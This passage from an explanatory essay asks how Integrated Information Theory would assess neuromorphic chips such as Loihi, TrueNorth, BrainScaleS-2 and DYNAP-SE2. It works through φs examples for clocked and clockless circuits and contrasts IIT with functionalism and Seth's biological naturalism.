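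The calculation would be harder than the one for the 117-gate computer, whose bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues expect neuromorphic designs to lack such bottlenecks, which would make them better candidates for high φs but would also require a full search. Even 30 units form more than a billion candidate sets, not counting partitions or coarser grains. The researchers therefore plan to sample states and partitions, estimate φs with a margin of error, and check the estimates on networks small enough to calculate exactly.

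They expect less trouble with the TPM, which they would derive from the machine's architecture and update rules. That is reasonable for a model, but a physical chip can differ from its design. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure reprogrammable digital chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. A TPM taken from the circuit diagram would have missed both effects.

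As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a φs calculation for a neuromorphic chip or a model of one. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) combines neuromorphic design with IIT, but it is a conceptual proposal. It also describes Φ as the information in the whole minus the sum of the information in its parts, which is not the current definition.

### Queues with and without a clock

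Small circuits can at least show whether removing the clock makes a difference. The illustrative comparison below uses the 2023 formula and assumes that every part is perfectly reliable and updates once per step.

A clocked shift register is a row of storage elements. At each tick, every element takes the value of the one before it, so bits move along the row in one direction. The last element has no effect on the others, so a partition that cuts its outputs makes no difference, and the φs of the row is 0.

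A Muller pipeline does a similar job without a clock, using a row of the C-elements described earlier. A stage turns on when the stage before it is on and the stage after it is off. It turns off when the stage before it is off and the stage after it is on, and otherwise keeps its value. Each stage therefore depends on both neighbors, and influence can run both ways along the row.

IIT requires such two-way influence, but it is not enough for a φs above 0. Suppose a pipeline has two stages, A and B. A source in front of them is on whenever A was off one step earlier, and a sink behind them copies B. These four gates go through a cycle of four states:

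| Source | A | B | Sink | Connection that makes no difference to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | source to A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | sink to B |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | source to A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | sink to B |

In the first row, A is on and can turn off only if B is on. B is off, so A will stay on whatever the source does. The source affects only A, so a partition that cuts the source's output changes nothing, and the φs of the four gates is 0. The other rows work the same way. Every neighboring pair has connections in both directions, but in each state one of the connections that the whole depends on has no effect.

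Joining the ends of the row to form a ring changes the result. Three C-elements in a ring, starting with one on, go through six states in a fixed order. In each state, the ring has a φs of 0.83, and no smaller set of its elements scores above 0. The least damaging partition puts noise on all the inputs of two elements. Each would still take its correct next value three times in four, so the loss is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, for each.

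A shift register also becomes a ring if its last element feeds its first. Influence then runs in one direction but returns to where it started, and a ring of three elements has a φs of 2.

| Circuit | φs as an open row | φs as a ring of three |
|---|---|---|
| Clocked shift register | 0 | 2 |
| Clockless C-elements | 0 | 0.83 |

The ring with a clock scores higher than the one without. But the figures for the shift register are based on time steps of a whole clock cycle. With finer steps, its elements hold their values most of the time, like those in the clocked pair of registers.

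Clocked circuits can also have the pipeline's two-way dependence. Engineers build clocked queues in which a stage passes on an item only when the next stage sends a "ready" signal. If every stage in such a queue followed the C-element's rule once per clock cycle, the queue's cycle-by-cycle TPM would be identical to the Muller pipeline's step-by-step TPM, and the φs would be identical too. Integration depends on the feedback and how strongly it affects the present state, and removing the clock neither creates feedback nor strengthens its effect.

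The ring of C-elements solves one problem with event-driven timing, because each change can count as one step. Only one element is due to change at any time, so unequal gate delays affect how long the cycle takes but not the order of its states. This did not work for the two gates that copied each other, because which one acted first was random.

### Neurons that take turns on one circuit

Most simulated neurons on TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker2 take turns on a shared update circuit. The obvious macro unit for such a neuron would span one model step, which on Loihi 2 is roughly 10,000 gate delays or more.

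The bits that store the neuron's state cannot form this unit by themselves. Between updates, they do not affect one another, so the group has a φs of 0 and fails the admissibility test. Adding the update circuit would connect them, but two units of the same complex may not share parts, so only one neuron on the core could include the circuit in its unit. The other neurons could not turn their inputs into a new state.

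Leaving the circuit in the background does not help either, because IIT also forbids macro units from sharing background units. This holds even if the neurons use the circuit at different times, because Marshall and colleagues assign each background unit to at most one macro unit for the whole calculation. The routers that carry spikes between cores raise the same problem.

For these reasons, simulated neurons in a time-multiplexed core are no better candidates for units than those in a conventional computer. Under the 2023 formula, the most likely result is many tiny complexes made of memory cells and short loops, each with a temporal grain close to that of the gates. Under the revised formula, their φs would be close to 0 at that grain, and the grain of a very reliable memory cell could again be about an hour.

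A whole core might be a better candidate for a unit than a neuron, since each core has its own update circuit. TrueNorth would then have 4,096 units. But to count as a unit, a core must be more integrated than anything inside it, and under the 2023 formula a single memory cell holding its value has a φs of 1. If cores did pass this test and formed a complex, each two-state unit would stand for up to 256 simulated neurons. The complex's structure might be rich, but it could not match that of the simulated network. This would be the second of the three outcomes in the proposal.

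How the cores synchronize could also affect the result. TrueNorth's global tick reaches every core, and if nothing flows back to it, it can only be a background unit. Loihi's barrier messages run both ways, because each core waits for the slowest one. Like the "ready" signal in a queue, they provide a form of feedback that a one-way tick lacks. But a barrier message shows only that a core has finished. It affects when the next step begins but normally not what the neurons do in it, so it is unlikely to make the neurons themselves more integrated.

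Loihi's steps also vary in length, whereas a macro unit's update grain is a fixed number of micro updates. A unit that spans exactly one step when the chip is quiet would span only part of one when it is busy. Under IIT, a system's grain can change with its state, so this does not rule out units that follow the model step, but their grain would have to change whenever the workload did.

### Neurons with their own circuits

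The analog neurons on BrainScaleS-2 and the DYNAP-SE2 are more promising units. Each neuron's capacitor and feedback circuit form a loop that no other neuron shares. The loop may still fail the admissibility test, because one of the neuron's parts, such as a single capacitor, might be more integrated than the whole circuit.

The synapses probably do not belong to the same unit as the neuron they feed. If a synapse sends current to the neuron and receives nothing back, a group that contains both has a φs of 0. The synapse could still be a background unit for the neuron that sends the spike, because it carries that neuron's influence and, in a simple design, no other neuron's.

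On the DYNAP-SE2, the difficulty arises between the sending neuron and the synapse, where spikes pass through a shared encoder and shared routers. If these stay in the background, they can carry the influence of only one neuron. In the earlier example of two memory cells with a single relay, influence survives in one direction at most, so the pair has a φs of 0. The same is true of two analog neurons that reach each other only through the same router, however brainlike their circuits are.

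The encoder could instead join the complex as a unit. It already has two-way connections with the neurons, because a neuron that fires has to wait for the encoder's acknowledgment. But a macro unit has only two states, so it could not record which of the many neurons had fired. The complex would be a star of neurons around a hub, not the network that the chip simulates.

Neuromorphic architectures lack the central processor of a conventional computer, but most save wiring by sending many neurons' spikes over the same channel. This sharing weakens the research proposal's expectation that they lack bottlenecks. BrainScaleS-2 also communicates its spikes digitally, so one would have to trace whether each of its connections has its own path or whether several neurons depend on the same digital circuit.

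A separate wire for every connection would avoid the problem but take up too much space. The DYNAP-SE2's optional resistive grid connects neighboring neurons without using the encoder or routers. If current can flow both ways through the grid, the most integrated part of the chip might be the grid rather than the spiking network that the chip's users care about.

### Possible grains of an analog neuron

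Analog circuits are also noisy. Under the revised formula, the φs of a single noisy neuron may peak over a longer update, as it did for the gate that keeps its value with probability 0.9.

As a rough illustration, suppose a neuron has two states and gradually loses its memory of which one it was in. After a time T, it is in the same state with probability

p = (1 + e^(−T/t)) / 2

where t is its time constant. For a single unit, the revised φs is highest at p = 0.744, which corresponds to T = 0.72t.

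| Neuron | Time constant | Interval with the highest revised φs |
|---|---|---|
| Analog neuron running 1,000 times faster than biology | 20 microseconds | 14 microseconds |
| Analog neuron at biological speed | 20 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| DYNAP-SE2 neuron with its longest memory | 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

A real membrane does not follow this two-state rule exactly. The calculation also covers only an isolated neuron, while the grain of a complex depends on how its units affect one another. Still, the example shows that the grain of an analog chip might depend on a user's settings as well as on how the chip was made. The absence of a clock also reveals little about the grain, since these neurons have no clock and their grains differ by a factor of more than 200,000.

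The source of the noise also matters. Permanent differences between two copies of a neuron circuit make them behave differently but do not make either one unpredictable. But random variation in temperature or supply voltage could be one of the fluctuating background conditions that Mayner and colleagues count as a source of alternatives. This variation could help an analog neuron at a coarse grain even if a complete micro model of the chip contained very little randomness.

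A high level of activity does not guarantee a high φs either. Marshall and colleagues distinguish inactive neurons, which are silent but could fire, from inactivated neurons, which cannot fire. Inactive neurons still contribute to integrated information, but inactivated ones do not. According to IIT, an event-driven chip with no spikes passing through it could therefore still be conscious, as long as its circuits could respond. Cutting the power to idle circuits, however, would remove their causal power and could change the complex even if the chip's output stayed the same.

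To determine the grain of either kind of chip, researchers would need to know which circuits serve only one neuron, which paths carry spikes from several neurons, how often a neuron's parts behave unpredictably, and whether any influence returns to where it started. They would also need to measure how strong these influences are in the chip's present state, which the two-stage pipeline shows is just as important.

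### Why others doubt that the hardware matters this way

Suppose the same spiking network runs on an ordinary processor, on Loihi 2 and on BrainScaleS-2. If all three carry out the computation that matters for consciousness, a computational functionalist has to draw the same conclusion about the consciousness of each, whereas IIT might imply a different conclusion for each.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, trace such disagreements to the level of description that each theory treats as critical. They distinguish five levels, including what a system computes and, just below that, its intrinsic causal structure. Moving a network to neuromorphic hardware could change the evidence at the causal level while leaving the computation the same. How much this should change someone's estimate of whether the machine is conscious depends on the weight they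 give each level. In illustrative assessments of current language models, their estimates range from below 0.01 to about 0.8 under different assumptions.

The functionalist's premise is easier to satisfy with a digital chip than with an analog one. As Seth points out, digital computers can approximate processes that involve continuous quantities or randomness, but generally cannot reproduce them exactly. An analog neuron and its digital simulation may therefore fire at slightly different times. A functionalist can reply that the exact timing need not matter, since people remain conscious even though their neurons never behave exactly the same way twice. But the functionalist then has to specify how close the match must be.

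Seth doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. Neurons do more than spike, and he cites research suggesting that some spikes help protect the cell from harmful by-products of its own metabolism. He also points to nitric oxide, a signaling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement for neurons would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an enormous number of places.

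Seth leaves open the possibility of artificial consciousness, which he considers more plausible as AI becomes more "brain-like and/or life-like". Neuromorphic chips are more like brains than conventional processors are, but they do not maintain or regenerate themselves as living cells do. Seth also suggests that hardware's functions depend more on its particular material as it becomes more analog or neuromorphic. An analog chip might therefore work more like a brain and still be unable to perform the specific functions that matter in a brain.

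Seth notes that a conventional computation depends only on the order of its steps, not on how long they take, and he lists fine-grained timing among the brain functions that might not be computational. Under IIT, the relative timing of a system's parts can matter to consciousness, but a uniform change of speed does not.

IIT and biological naturalism can partly agree about metabolism. If the chemistry inside a neuron changes how it responds to other neurons, a complete transition probability matrix (TPM) of the brain includes that effect. A chip without an equivalent effect would have a different TPM, so IIT could deny that the chip shares the brain's experience without requiring the chip to be alive. The two views conflict only over whether a nonliving silicon system would be conscious if it reproduced the brain's causal structure, including the effects of metabolism. IIT holds that it would,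 while biological naturalism denies this.
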